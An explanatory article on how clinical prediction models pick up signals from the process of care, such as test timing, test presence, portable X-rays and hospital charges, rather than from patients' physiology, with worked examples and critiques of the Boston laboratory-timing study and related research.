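# Healthcare-process signals: how models predict patient outcomes from traces of care

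## What a medical record shows besides the illness

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the chance that the patient has a disease now, or that an event such as death or a return to hospital will follow. Many developers build these models from routine records, which hospitals and practices keep in the course of ordinary work and did not design for research. A blood result or chest X-ray is in the record because someone ordered the test.

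A medical record mixes two sorts of information. A *physiological signal* comes from the patient's body, such as a white blood cell count or the state of the lungs on an X-ray. A *process signal* comes from how staff organised or delivered the care, such as the hour of an order, the scanner, the ward or the number of earlier visits. One entry often carries both, and even specialists confuse them. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) describes a case in which researchers attributed a 24-hour rhythm in critically ill patients' blood glucose to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of the rhythm to staff sampling the sicker patients more often.

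### Scoring a model against what happened

To train and test a model, developers need an answer for each past patient, called a label. The label is often an expert's opinion, such as a radiologist's reading of a film. A model scored against these labels can at best match the expert, and it is marked wrong whenever it disagrees, even if the expert was mistaken. An *outcome-anchored label* records what later happened to the patient, such as death or readmission. The expert's reading can then be scored as a prediction too, and the model can score higher.

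A model may score higher than an expert on outcome labels because it detects something in the body that the expert overlooks, or because it uses traces of care that the expert ignored. The expert was right to ignore them, because the question was whether the lungs showed pneumonia, not who would die within three years. We can't tell from the score alone which explanation is correct.

Outcome labels also partly reflect decisions about care. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) labelled each of 14,199 pneumonia patients from 78 American hospitals as alive or dead. They counted patients as alive if the hospital discharged or transferred them, or if they were still in hospital after 60 days. A patient who was transferred to another hospital and died the next morning would therefore count as a survivor. Readmission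 depends even more on care decisions, since a doctor has to decide to admit the patient again.

Most comparisons in this field use the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The curve plots the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags against the share without it whom it also flags, as the cutoff moves from strict to lax. An expert who only answers yes or no gives a single point on that plot, and the AUC is then one half plus half the difference between the two shares.

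Studies that follow patients over time often report a *hazard ratio* instead, which is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another over the follow-up period. A hazard ratio of 2 for death means that patients in the first group die at twice the rate of patients in the second.

### Three routes from care to outcome

When a doctor examines a patient, suspects something and orders a test or treatment, the order is a trace of that suspicion. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *clinician-initiated data* for entries that exist because a clinician chose to act, such as non-routine test orders, prescriptions and referrals. Test results are never included. The order for a blood count is included if a worried doctor requests it in the middle of the night, but not if every patient on the ward gets one at dawn.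 For many common tests, the time of the request predicts death within three years better than the result does.

The presence or absence of data in a patient's record can also give information about the patient's health, which Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020) call *informative presence* in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*. They distinguish it from ordinary missing data because nobody intended to collect the absent values. They use *informative observation* for cases where the timing or frequency of measurements is informative. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, using the American Society of Anesthesiologists' grading of physical health. Severely ill patients (class 4) had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1), and nearly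 seven times as many days with medication orders.

Estimating missing laboratory values does not remove the information in the pattern of measurement. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a 2026 model that predicts diagnoses, not deaths, in cancer patients, with a separate model trained to estimate the laboratory values that nobody had measured. According to the paper, the main model still has partial access to the pattern of measurement, and the researchers ran control analyses to see how much it contributes.

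Apparent informative presence may also be an artifact of how a database codes its values. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model on the same 14,199 pneumonia patients and found a lower risk of death where the record had a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test. They inferred that doctors do not order the test for patients who look healthy. But Cooper and colleagues had warned that this database codes both normal and absent values as zero, so the lower risk may simply be that of patients with working kidneys. Heart rate had the same defect. The record had a zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

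Hospitals send patients to different places, with different staff and machines, depending on whether they can walk, arrive by ambulance or come from a nursing home. Any data that identifies the place therefore also indicates the average risk of the patients there, even if no one has judged the risk of this particular patient. The 46 variables that Cooper and colleagues used included, under patient history, admission through the emergency room and admission from a nursing home. Both describe a person's path through the system, though a frail person is more likely to take that path.

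The meaning of a patient's path through care depends on local arrangements. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for readmission within 30 days at one large hospital, and its strongest predictors were counts of recent visits. One patient, with 19 inpatient stays in the past year, had a predicted risk of 93%, against a base rate of about 9%. Yet a very high count of outpatient visits, 100 to 200 in a year, lowered the predicted risk. Many of those patients were getting regular care because they came in for dialysis once or twice a week. A hospital that runs its dialysis elsewhere would not have this pattern. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues think developers have to retrain models for each institution because doctors' habits differ from place to place, even though disease works much the same everywhere.

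**Treatment changes the outcome.** Unlike a diagnosis, which generally doesn't depend on what the doctor thinks, a prognosis assumes a certain standard of care, so if some patients get more care than others, the death rate reflects it. The best-known case comes from a project in Pittsburgh in the 1990s, which looked for pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The team tried eight methods, including neural networks and a program that learns if-then rules. According to Caruana, who was on the team, the rule learner found that patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. Without hospital care their risk is much higher,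 so a model that sent "low-risk" patients home would have sent home some of the people in most danger. The neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression (a standard weighted-sum method) on one dataset, but the team judged it too risky to use. They could have repaired the asthma error, but they had no way to see what similar errors the network had learned. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but a person could find that weight and change it.

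The asthma effect is better supported than the explanation for it. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues found the effect again using a newer method on the 1980s patients, along with similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which they suspected had similar causes. They did not report how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care, or how those patients fared compared with asthmatic patients who did not. In lecture slides, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner, which could lower their death rate even without intensive care. Under either explanation, the low risk comes from care, and it is unsafe to assume that it would hold at home.

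No test on held-out patients would have caught the error, because doctors had treated those patients the same way. Such a model can still score well. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, report that the clinicians wanted at least 99% of the patients whom a model called low-risk to survive. One version of the project's rule learner met that standard, with 15 deaths among the 1,521 of 4,352 test patients it called low-risk. But all 1,521 were in hospital, as Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledge. The project had to assume, as Cooper and colleagues explain, that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. Correcting the asthma weight by hand would, if anything, have lowered the model's score on the test patients,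 because the pattern was true among them. Sending patients home or to hospital at random would test the assumption cleanly, but Cooper and colleagues rule that out as unethical.

### A worked example with portable films

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 inpatients, each with a chest X-ray. For 200 of them, staff took a *portable film*, an X-ray made at the bedside with a mobile machine, usually because the patient cannot easily move or stand. The other 800 had ordinary films taken standing up. Of the 200 patients with portable films, 40 die, and of the 800 with upright films, 20 die. One model predicts who will die using only whether the film is portable. An expert examines the lungs and, in each group, flags half of the patients who will die and 15% of those who will live.

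| | Portable | Upright | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Deaths | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Survivors | 160 | 780 | 940 |
| Deaths the expert flags | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Survivors the expert flags | 24 | 117 | 141 |
| AUC of the "portable" model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| AUC of the expert | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 |

The model's AUC of 0.75 comes from pairing every patient who died with every survivor, which makes 60 × 940 = 56,400 pairs. In 31,200 of them, the patient who died had the portable film and the survivor had the upright one, so the model ranks the pair correctly. In 22,000, both had the same kind of film, and each tie counts as half a correct pair. The model ranks the remaining 3,200 incorrectly. The AUC is therefore (31,200 + 11,000) / 56,400, or about 0.75. The expert flags 50% of deaths and 15% of survivors, which gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.50 − 0.15) / 2 =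 0.675.

The model outperforms the expert across the whole hospital without using any image of the lungs. Within each film type, however, it gives every patient the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUC is 0.5. The expert's AUC is 0.675 in both groups because the expert's skill doesn't depend on film type.

Suppose a third reader sees exactly what the expert sees in the lungs and also takes account of the film type. The best ranking puts flagged portable patients at the top, then unflagged portable, flagged upright and unflagged upright. Its AUC is about 0.82. A developer could truthfully report this as a clear improvement on the expert's 0.675, even though the reader knows nothing more about anyone's lungs. This case is harder to catch than the pure "portable" model because its AUC within each film type falls only to the expert's level, not to 0.5.

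The example also shows why a large hazard ratio can occur with a modest AUC. If all patients are followed for the same length of time and the hazard in each group is constant, 20% of patients dying in one group and 2.5% in the other corresponds to a hazard ratio of nearly 9. But a third of the deaths occur in the upright group, and the model ranks none of the patients who died there above any survivor. The hospital X-ray studies would have to show how much of this happens with real films.

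### When the signal is accurate and adds nothing

Process signals can still be valid predictors. In the invented hospital, patients with portable films do die eight times as often. Sisk and colleagues reviewed 36 papers on methods for using informative presence or observation in prediction, and recommend that developers consider using the pattern of which data are present as a model input. Of the 36 papers, 24 do this, for example with a variable that is 1 if a test is absent and 0 if it was run. For some purposes, the source of a model's accuracy hardly matters. As Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues note, a model that relies on doctors' behaviour can help a manager plan staffing by estimating how many very sick patients are in the hospital tonight.

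A model that learns from doctors' decisions can be of little use when it is meant to advise those same doctors. Suppose a doctor suspects a heart attack in a patient with chest pain and orders a test for troponin, a blood marker of damage to the heart muscle. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how a model can learn that a heart attack is more likely when troponin has been ordered, add the patient's age and other illnesses, and predict death in hospital very well. But the order only reflects what the doctor already suspected. The prediction can also mislead. If the test comes back normal, the doctor drops the idea, but the model still reports high risk because the order is still in the record. If the doctor then runs more tests to find out why the risk is high, those orders enter the record too, and the record now reflects behaviour that the model's training data did not contain.

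In *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, Groenwold (2020) used simulated patients to show how a model that relies on missing data can fail when doctors change whom they measure. In general practice, for example, a missing cholesterol test is a good sign because the doctor probably saw no reason to order one. Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients with one factor that doctors could measure and one that was never recorded, and made the chance of measurement depend on both. A model that used missing measurements as a predictor reached an AUC of 0.70 on new patients, compared with 0.66 for a model that had the measurable factor for everyone, because the gaps carried information about the unrecorded factor. When doctors instead measured a random half of the patients, the first model's AUC fell to 0.54. When they measured everyone, it ranked patients as well as the comparison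 model, at 0.66, but overestimated their risk by about ten percentage points on average. When they measured no one, it gave every patient the same score and its AUC was 0.5.

Groenwold stresses that this is one artificial dataset, and the size of the drop would differ elsewhere. He expects doctors' test-ordering habits to change most where they can see what the model uses. They may go on ordering tests as before if the model runs inside the record system and only flags high-risk patients, but probably not if it is a printed score chart that lists a missing cholesterol test as a point in the patient's favour.

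## Laboratory tests: when they were ordered and what they found

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 people to measure how much the timing of a test matters in real hospitals, which Groenwold couldn't do with simulated patients. For each of 272 common laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals, they compared how well the result predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later with how well the time of the order did.

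Earlier work had suggested that the timing of tests would be predictive. Hripcsak and Albers had argued that a medical record measures a patient's state only indirectly, because it depends on how and when staff record things. Agniel and colleagues summarise three findings by the pair and their co-workers. Patients with kidney failure were more likely than healthier patients to have their creatinine (a kidney marker) measured between 10 pm and 6 am. The timing of glucose measurements could be used to group patients by state of health. In a study of 24 tests, ordering patterns differed between hospital admissions and day surgery. Pivovarov analysed 70 tests in 14,000 patients and found that the time between consecutive tests adds information beyond the result.

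By contrast, Dahlem had earlier found that the timing of diagnosis codes predicted relatively little. Agniel and colleagues suggest that a test order may reveal more about a doctor's concerns than the diagnosis the doctor finally records.

### How the Boston study worked

Everyone in the study had at least one clinical encounter at Brigham and Women's Hospital or Massachusetts General Hospital between 28 July 2005 and 27 July 2006. The researchers excluded patients who were over 89 or whose age or sex was unknown, and extracted the remaining patients' records back to July 2001. The 272 tests are all the tests with numeric results that at least 1,000 patients had in the final year, except HIV tests, which the researchers excluded for privacy. For each patient and test, they randomly picked one order from the final year and noted the most recent earlier order of the same test, if there was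 one. This gave nearly 8.9 million observations.

They then split the variables for each observation into two groups. The *result variables* are the value and a flag for abnormally high or low values. The *process variables* are the hour of the order, the day of the week and, if the patient had an earlier test of the same kind, the number of hours between the two tests.

For each test they fitted a set of small models, all of which include the patient's age, sex and race. Older people have more blood tests and die sooner, so without this adjustment almost any test would seem to predict death. The simplest model uses only these three variables. The others add a single variable, all the result variables, all the process variables, or everything. The model that adds only the process variables is a *process-only baseline*. Any improvement it makes over the simplest model comes without information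 about the test results.

The models are generalised additive models with a logistic link. For hour and weekday, the model has roughly this form:

log(odds of survival) = constant + terms for age, sex and race + f(hour) + g(weekday)

The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying, and f and g are curves that the software fits to the data. Curves are needed because very low and very high white cell counts are both associated with early death, and a straight line can't fall at both ends.

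The data on "three-year survival" are less precise than the name implies. The researchers had no dates of death, so they used whether the hospital record listed the patient as alive on 27 July 2009, three years after the last possible visit and nearly four after the first. The hospitals learned of most deaths by matching names and other details against a federal death file, so a wrong or missing detail could leave a death unrecorded.

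### A normal white cell count at four in the morning

White blood cells fight infection, and a normal count is about 4,000 to 10,000 per microlitre of blood. About a third of the patients (227,505) had their count measured in the final year, and 92.9% of them survived, against 95.0% of the whole cohort. The tested patients were about four years older on average, but after adjustment for age, sex and race, their odds of death were still 1.45 times those of untested patients.

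The result matters too. Survival was 94.3% with a normal count, 86.7% with a low one and 87.9% with a high one. But the timing can outweigh the result, as these survival rates show:

| A normal count, taken | Survival | An abnormal count, taken | Survival if low | Survival if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at 4 am | 85.4% | at 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| on a Sunday | 87.8% | on a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
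| less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | a year or more after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal blood count at 4 am died at about twice the rate of patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm. Agniel and colleagues attribute this to doctors generally seeing only sick patients in the middle of the night. The widest gap is in the bottom row, where patients with a normal count whose doctor had ordered another within the past day were about eight times as likely to die as patients with a low count and no other count for a year.

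These survival rates are unadjusted, so they still reflect any age difference between the 4 am and 4 pm patients. They also compare groups that differ in both test time and result, so they don't show that the white cell count is useless to a doctor at 4 am. For white cells, the model with both result and process variables performed better than the models with only one kind.

In October 2018 the BMJ corrected the chart of survival by hour in *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018). The journal had printed the vertical axis from 0 to 1.0 instead of 0.6 to 1.0, so a reader would take the 85.4% point for about 64%. The correction did not change the percentages in the text.

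### What "118 of 174" counts

According to the abstract, the presence of an order, whatever the result, was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). The timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did for 118 of 174 tests (68%).

The first result is solid. Patients who had a given test were more likely to die for 211 of the tests and less likely to die for the other 22. Blood gas measurements, which doctors mostly order for people who are struggling to breathe or are critically ill, had some of the highest odds of death. The 22 tests include cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine checkups. An order for a cholesterol test suggests that the patient was well enough for a doctor to consider their risk of heart disease over the next ten years.

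The second result comes only from the models that used two consecutive tests, which the researchers built for 210 of the 272 tests. For 36 of the 210, neither timing nor results improved on age, sex and race. Timing was more predictive than results for 118 of the remaining 174, which is 68% of the 174 but 56% of the 210 and 43% of all 272. According to the paper's summary box, timing is more predictive "for most tests". That is true of the tests with two-test models, but this result doesn't show that it holds for a patient's first test.

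The comparison looks different when the models have only one test to work with. Agniel and colleagues report which single variable, added to age, sex and race, predicted survival best:

| Best single variable | One test (248 tests) | Two consecutive tests (210 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the result | 106 (43%) | 56 (27%) |
| High or low flag | 20 (8%) | 12 (6%) |
| Hour of the day | 104 (42%) | 47 (22%) |
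| Day of the week | 14 (6%) | 7 (3%) |
| Time since the last test | not available | 76 (36%) |
| None better than age, sex and race | 4 (2%) | 12 (6%) |

With one test on record, the two kinds of variable were nearly tied. A result variable ranked first for 126 tests and a process variable for 118 (which matches the headline figure only by coincidence). With two tests on record, process variables ranked first for 130 tests and result variables for 68, and in more than half of those 130 the top variable was the time since the last test. The headline finding therefore depends heavily on that interval, which exists only for patients who have already been tested.

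The two columns also cover different people, because the second includes only patients whose record contains an earlier test of the same kind. Among these patients, a short interval often means a hospital stay with daily blood tests, so the interval may capture much of the information in a variable the models lacked, namely whether the patient was in hospital at the time.

The two sides are also slightly unbalanced, because the laboratory's flag mostly repeats the information in the value, whereas hour, weekday and interval are three separate facts.

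None of these counts measures how large the wins were, because a narrow win counts the same as a wide one. Agniel and colleagues state that they were testing only which kind of variable did better, not measuring absolute accuracy.

As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with readmission within 30 days as the outcome. Process variables predicted better than test values in 56 of 70 tests (80%), a larger share than in the main analysis. This time the hour was the best single variable most often, in 46 of 107 tests, against 16 for the value and 11 for the interval. Readmission is partly a care decision, which may partly explain these results.

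### Which tests favour the result

In the two-test models, the result was a stronger predictor than the timing for 56 tests. The best model used both for 30 of these, including troponin, two markers of heart failure (BNP and NT-proBNP), lactate, albumin, haemoglobin and the pressures of oxygen and carbon dioxide in arterial blood. It used the result alone for the other 26, including fibrinogen and D-dimer (both to do with clotting), the acidity of arterial blood and several measurements on spinal fluid.

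The tests whose timing predicts outcomes better than their results do include much of the ordinary blood panel: sodium, potassium, creatinine, glucose, calcium, platelets, liver enzymes and white cells. Doctors order these for nearly everyone, from healthy people at annual checkups to dying patients in intensive care, and most results are close to normal. The time of the order helps to tell these patients apart. Doctors order troponin or a spinal fluid count only when they suspect a specific problem, so the timing adds less, and the result helps show whether the suspicion was right. Agniel and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits most of their list.

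This doesn't fit every test in the table, and some of the sorting looks like noise. The result was the better predictor for haemoglobin and the timing was better for haematocrit, although both measure how much red cell material is in the blood and usually come from the same tube. CK-MB and CPK-MB are two names for the same heart enzyme, yet they are on opposite sides of the table. Among tumour markers, the result was the better predictor for CA-125, while the timing was better for CEA, CA 15-3 and CA 19-9. When near-duplicate tests are on different sides, the margin was probably thin, so it would be unwise to rely on the classification of any one test.

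Sodium and potassium also appear twice each, and the difference between their versions may be meaningful. Timing is the better predictor for the ordinary versions, while the result is the better predictor for those labelled "blood". The "blood" versions probably come from blood gas machines, which also measure oxygen and acidity, so doctors would mostly have ordered them for acutely ill patients. If so, whether timing or the result predicts better can depend on why the test was ordered.

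### Daily rhythms

The most obvious objection is that the hour of a test may reflect biology as well as care. Levels of many substances in the blood rise and fall over the day, and Agniel and colleagues acknowledge that controlled studies have confirmed this for some laboratory tests. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* cites an analysis of about 500,000 blood draws in which the normal range for thyroid hormone depended on the time of day and other factors. Agniel and colleagues conclude that the hour may be predictive for both reasons and that more research is needed to separate them.

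The objection is weaker than this concession suggests. A daily rhythm changes the result a patient would get at 4 am compared with 4 pm, but the hour-only model doesn't use results. If doctors tested people at random hours, the hour of the test would not help predict who was going to die, however strongly white cell counts rose and fell. The hour can predict death only if sicker people are tested at different hours from healthier people. That difference comes mostly from how care is delivered, though illnesses that tend to strike at certain hours could contribute a little.

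The body's daily rhythms could still bias the comparison in favor of timing. A model that has the value but not the hour must treat a 4 am count and a 4 pm count alike, which makes the value look less predictive than it is. But no rhythm of the body explains why a normal count on Sunday went with the same survival as an abnormal one on Wednesday.

### Doctors at night, or the morning blood round

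A stronger objection is that a 4 am blood draw may be routine. Many hospital wards draw everyone's blood before dawn so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds. On such a ward, the 4 am timing of a count shows only that the patient is in hospital.

Agniel and colleagues checked this for white blood cell tests. Early morning tests were much more likely than afternoon tests to come from inpatients, and controlling for the clinical setting explained "some, but not all" of the association between the hour of the test and survival. This is like comparing patients within each film type in the invented hospital above. It shows that the hour predicted survival partly because it indicated who had been admitted.

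The morning round of blood draws appears to be common. Colacci, Loffler and colleagues (2026), in *Early Morning Blood Draw Timing and Frequency Among Hospitalized Patients*, counted about 3.6 million blood draws on the general medicine wards of 18 Ontario hospitals between 2015 and 2022. They excluded the emergency department, intensive care and the first 24 hours of each admission, when blood tests are usually urgent. Of the remaining draws, 30.3% were between 4 and 7 am. Patients with at least one early draw were only a little sicker on admission than patients with none (median severity score 20 against 17).

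The differences between hospitals were far larger than the differences between patients. At one hospital 6.9% of draws fell between 4 and 7 am, and at another 69.4% did. Colacci and colleagues put this down to staffing, workflow, doctors' habits and local improvement projects. They had no data on what later happened to the patients, so their study can't show how well a 4 am draw predicts death in Ontario. It does make it hard to believe that 4 am means the same thing in every hospital. A model that learned the Boston meaning would be reading a different clock at the hospital where two-thirds of ward blood is drawn before seven. (Intensive care units differ between hospitals in how often they measure things, too.)

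The meaning of a test's hour also depends on which event the record timed. According to *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a laboratory test can have separate times for the order, the planned and actual collection, and the preliminary and final results. A doctor may order tomorrow's blood count at 3 pm and a nurse may collect it at 4 am, so the order time gives information about the doctor and the collection time about the ward. Agniel and colleagues describe their hour as the hour of the order. Anyone who repeats the analysis elsewhere has to check which of the five times the database kept, and whether the date-shifting that many hospitals use to hide patients' identities preserved the hour and the weekday.

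### Simple models and old data

Each Boston model uses only a patient's age, sex and race and data from one kind of test, with no diagnoses, drugs or smoking history. Agniel and colleagues kept the models simple to compare the two kinds of variable on equal terms. They say that for a proper survival model they would have included far more variables and analysed the two hospitals separately. So the study doesn't show how much the hour of a test would add to a model that already had a full medical history. It might add little, since diagnoses also show who is seriously ill.

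The data were already old when the paper came out and are now two decades old. Agniel and colleagues thought their age was unlikely to change the overall conclusions, but advised developers to update any model that uses process variables. The Ontario figures support this advice. The overall share of early draws barely changed over seven years, but it fell by up to 13.2% a year at eight of the hospitals and rose by up to 7.2% a year at another eight.

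Nobody seems to have rerun the 272-test comparison on recent records, although the researchers offered their dataset to anyone who asked. The closest recent study is a preprint, *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (Hendel, 2026), which used records from intensive care units in two hospital systems to predict whether staff would record the onset of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next 12 hours. It differs from the 272-test comparison in predicting a diagnosis rather than death, and in measuring time as hours since admission rather than hour of the day.

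Hendel's process-only baseline used the hour of the stay and the number of times staff had measured each variable in the past six hours. It reached an AUC of 0.761 on patients not used in training, and adding the clinical values raised this to 0.779. The hour of the stay alone reached 0.728, higher than the 0.681 from the values and counts without the hour.

This partly answers the complaint about simple models, because Hendel's models used many measurements at once and the hour still accounted for most of their predictive performance. But the gain of 0.018 probably underestimates what physiology could add. That comparison used only clinical values from the current hour, and most tests have no result in any given hour. When Hendel filled the gaps with each patient's last known value, the model without the hour improved from 0.681 to 0.732, still below the baseline. He doesn't report results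 for that version with the hour added.

A model like this relies heavily on judgements that staff have already made. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, argue that developers who want a model to warn doctors early should test it on the period before anyone has shown signs of suspicion.

### Patients who never had the test

In Boston, patients who had no white cell count test survived more often than patients who had one, even those whose count was normal. The paper doesn't give the untested patients' survival rate, but it can be calculated from the other figures as about 96%, compared with 94.3% for patients with a normal result.

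Hofman, Lucke and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of 90-day mortality in older patients*, found the same ordering in a much sicker group. They studied 3,291 people aged 70 or over who came to the emergency department of Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands in 2012, excluding those who died in the department or needed resuscitation on arrival. Within 90 days, 347 (10.5%) had died.

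| Sodium result | Patients | Deaths within 90 days | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not measured | 873 | 37 (4%) | 0.36 |
| Normal | 1,862 | 208 (11%) | 1 (reference) |
| Low | 391 | 65 (17%) | 1.53 |
| High | 165 | 37 (22%) | 2.14 |

Patients without a sodium test were less likely to die than patients with a normal result, probably because Leiden staff ordered blood tests only when they saw a medical need. Nearly a fifth of the patients had come in with a limb problem, and someone with a broken wrist and no other complaint may not need a blood test. The ratio of 0.36 is not adjusted for age or anything else. Hofman and colleagues did adjust the ratio for having any blood test, accounting for age, sex, time and manner of arrival, main complaint, vital signs and other factors. After adjustment, patients with a blood test died at 3.44 times the rate of patients without one, almost the same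 as the unadjusted 3.52. None of the other factors they adjusted for had a higher hazard ratio.

Hofman and colleagues deliberately used test orders rather than results because they wanted a screening tool that would work soon after a patient arrives. Staff usually order the tests within minutes, but results take at least an hour.

Time of day predicted death less well in Leiden than in Boston. Patients who arrived between midnight and 8 am died at 1.62 times the rate of daytime arrivals before adjustment and 1.27 times the rate after it, and the adjusted result was consistent with no difference. Only 55 of the night arrivals died, so this isn't strong evidence against a real effect. But it is what one would expect if the hour is mostly a proxy for how ill patients are, because the Leiden models, unlike the Boston ones, also included vital signs and the patient's complaint.

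### Why no dataset can split a test cleanly in two

The Boston and Leiden results raise the question of how much of a blood test's ability to predict survival comes from what it measures in the blood, and how much from the decision to order it. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* that, in general, this can't be determined from a single dataset.

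The Leiden sodium figures show why. Of the 873 patients with no sodium test, 37 died. If staff had tested all 873, they might have found abnormal sodium in all 37 patients who died and normal sodium in all 836 survivors, so the test would have identified every death in the group. Or abnormal results might have been just as common among the survivors, and the test would not have distinguished the two groups. The hospital's records are consistent with both possibilities. If doctors decide whether to test based on what they suspect the result will be, the tested patients are no guide to what the untested patients' results would have been.

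Shahin and colleagues measure this with mutual information, the amount, in bits, that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The total information that the order and the true level provide about the outcome is the information from the order alone plus what the level adds once we know whether the test was ordered. The first part can be calculated from the data. So can the tested patients' contribution to the second part, but the untested patients' contribution could be anything from zero to all of the remaining uncertainty about which of them will die. In a small example of theirs, two sets of assumptions about the untested patients fit the same records perfectly but give totals of 0.247 and 0.556 bits.

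Many developers store an unmeasured value as −1, but this doesn't separate the order's contribution from the value's, because the value column then also records whether anyone ordered the test. A method that tries to divide the credit will count the order's contribution as shared between the two. A model could then appear to use lactate levels when it was using only the doctor's suspicion of sepsis. Restricting the analysis to tested patients avoids the code, but everyone in that group had the order, so its contribution can't be measured.

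Agniel and colleagues compared timing with results only among patients who had the test, so the comparison is fair for that group. Their 68% figure does not mean that 68% of tests, or 68% of the information in a test, is about care rather than the body.

The proof doesn't apply when staff test everyone, or when the decision to test is unrelated to the result among patients with the same outcome and other recorded data. Shahin and colleagues recommend using measurements routinely taken from every patient where they exist, and deliberately varying who gets tested where possible. Routine measurements are scarcer than one might expect. In the Leiden emergency department, 23% of patients over 70 had no recorded blood pressure.

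## Hospital charges and sepsis alerts: predictions that follow the clinician

Shahin and colleagues proved that it is generally impossible to tell from a single dataset how much of a blood test's predictive value comes from the order and how much from the result. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a model the orders without the results. They took the orders from hospital bills in a commercial database of American hospital stays. The bills list the tests, drugs and procedures that a hospital charged for, and the database contains no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes.

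### Predicting death from a bill

The study covers 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The researchers predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a long stay (seven days or more), using three sets of inputs. The smallest set was age, sex, race, marital status and type of insurance. The next added what the hospital records when the patient arrives, such as whether the admission was an emergency, where the patient came from and the specialty of the admitting doctor. The largest added every charge from the first calendar day, out of 36,089 possible charge codes.

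The paper shows one such first-day bill, for a patient with a heart attack. The bill includes a heart tracing, an ultrasound of the heart, a chest X-ray, two troponin tests, two blood cultures, aspirin, a blood thinner, a drug that removes excess fluid, an antibiotic and a room with a heart monitor. Anyone with medical training could tell from this list that the doctors were treating a heart attack and were also worried about an infection.

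A process-only baseline is a model that uses only such data. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues compared theirs with a 2018 benchmark by Rajkomar and colleagues, who had trained neural networks on the full records of 216,221 patients, including notes, vital signs and test results.

| Outcome | Share of stays | AUC, charges model | AUC, full-record benchmark | Pairs misranked per 100 (charges / benchmark) |
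|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.7% | 0.89 | 0.95 | 11 / 5 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.77 | 29 / 23 |
| Long stay | 20.7% | 0.82 | 0.86 | 18 / 14 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues say that the charges model "only modestly underperformed" the benchmark. That is fair for predicting long stays but a bit generous for predicting death, where the benchmark made fewer than half as many ranking errors as the charges model (the last column, which is 100 minus the AUC in percent).

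### What the gap can show

To build a process-only baseline, a developer fixes the outcome and the moment of prediction, removes every input that contains a measurement of the body, and trains a model on what remains. The developer then compares this model with the full model on the same patients. If the two score about the same, the full model's score is not evidence that it detected anything the staff had not already acted on.

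The charges study could not make the comparison on the same patients because its database has no test results. The two AUC columns therefore describe different patients in different hospitals over different time windows. Some of these differences put the charges model at a disadvantage. A patient who arrived at 11:30 pm contributed half an hour of charges, while the benchmark had a full 24 hours for everyone. Removing identifying details had also made the order of events within a day unreliable, so the model could not use the hour of a test, which predicted survival well in Boston. The benchmark team also used over 200,000 processor-hours for tuning, compared with less than a day for the charges models.

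The charges study also had the advantage of about 200 times as many cases. Its AUC counts pairs of patients from different hospitals, which differ in *case mix*, the kinds of patients they treat and how ill those patients are. If the charges are a clue to the type of hospital, a model can rank some of these pairs correctly without separating any two patients in the same hospital. The paper describes its test set in two ways, as the stays from 2018 and as a random tenth of all stays. With a random split, the same person could have stays in both the training and test data.

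The gap of 0.06 doesn't isolate the contribution of physiology. Some of the benchmark's lead may come from its doctors' notes and more detailed timing, which are richer process signals. The charges also reflect physiology indirectly, since a doctor orders the drug that removes fluid after finding fluid. Every version of the model also includes age. A developer can reach an AUC of 0.89 without any measurements of the body, but that doesn't show that the state of the body hardly matters.

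The baseline also does not show that the benchmark networks relied on orders, because two models can reach similar scores from different information. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues say a model has to exceed their figures before it can guide decisions about individual patients. This test is crude, because a model that scored 0.85 from vital signs alone might be useful if it flagged patients whom doctors had overlooked, while one that scored 0.93 from more detailed order data might not be.

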